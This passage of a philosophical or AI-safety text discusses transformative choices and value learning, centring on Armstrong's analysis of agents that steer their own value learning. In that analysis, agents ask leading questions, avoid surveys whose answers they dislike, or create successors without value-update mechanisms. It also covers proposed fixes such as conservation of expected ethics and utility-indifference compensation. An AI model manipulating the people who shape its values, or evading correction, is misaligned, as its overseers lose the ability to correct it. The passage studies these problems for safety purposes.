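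Suppose someone rates a childless life 5 and parenthood 4, but expects to rate parenthood 8 after having a child. The reflection principle would require them to rate it 8 now. That makes sense if parents have learned how good parenthood is, but much less sense if having a child gives people new tastes, because the later judgement then has no special authority over the present one. And if Paul is right that people can't foresee the value of the experience at all, they have no expected rating to use.

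Richard Pettigrew replied in 2015 that people can treat their future utilities as uncertain and average over the possibilities. For choices that change the chooser, Pettigrew later proposed giving weight to the utilities of past, present and future selves. If the person above would still give a childless life 5 later on, and the future self gets weight w, parenthood scores 4(1 − w) + 8w, which is more than 5 whenever w is above 1/4. The method gives a definite answer once someone has chosen w.

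London and Mohseni exclude transformative experience from their results, but it could matter for a courier that learns from its customers. If the designers assign the courier to the streets around a hospital, they can predict that quiet will rise in its ordering. This is fine if patients there need more quiet and the new ordering applies only there, but not if the courier applies what it learned to the whole city. If the courier can choose its own district, it can also choose how its values will change.

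### Agents that influence their own evidence

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studies agents that learn their values from people and can affect what those people tell them. An agent might ask leading questions, or question people when they're tired. With the standard revision operators, it could steer its values just by choosing which survey to read last, since the latest input takes priority.

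In Armstrong's deliberately silly example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should value baking cakes or causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which it should value. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The expected utility of asking depends on how the agent evaluates its future choices.

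| How the agent evaluates asking | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| By its present, evenly divided values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have after the answer, which it can't predict | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have after the answer, which it knows will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the agent avoids learning because it judges its future choices by its present values. Armstrong's first requirement removes this mistake. In each possible world, the agent must weight every utility function by that function's probability of being correct *in that world*, given the answer the agent receives there.

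The third row shows why that isn't enough. The agent knows the answer will be "cake", but until it asks, it remains evenly divided and can count the three deaths as worth 1.5. For the same reason, a courier that expected residents to favor quiet but found it easier to save money could avoid surveying them.

Armstrong's remedy is "conservation of expected ethics", a reflection principle for values. For every utility function u, the expected future probability that u is correct must equal its present probability, whichever action a the agent takes. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" if it asks must then already value only cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

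This condition still leaves a loophole for statements that mix facts and values. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is the easy one. It will find out before acting, so it expects 1.5. Now it learns that, if it asks, a reliable source will say that the right choice is the harder one. After hearing this, the agent would make one of whatever is hard and expect only 1. It would rather not ask, although asking leaves the overall probabilities of "cake" and "death" at one half each. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold conditional on every fact h:

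E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h).

Given that deaths are easy, for example, the agent must already give no probability to death being right.

Armstrong concedes that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. The alternative he offers is to compensate the agent for changes in its values. When it switches from utility function u to v, its score becomes

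v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch is blocked),

plus a constant from earlier switches. If the courier expects 4 under its new values and would have expected 10 under its old ones, the correction adds 6. Its expected score is 10 either way, so it has no reason to prevent the switch or bring it about.

An agent built like this does not care what it will value later. If the courier knows that quiet will move up in its ranking tomorrow, it will still accept any amount of future noise for a tiny saving today. Armstrong also cites work by Soares and colleagues showing that such an agent may not protect the mechanism that updates its values, and may create other agents that lack it.

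Giving someone else control of the survey is simpler for the courier. If the designers fix the sample, the questions and the revision date in advance, the courier has fewer ways to influence the answers, though it can still affect them by how it drives.
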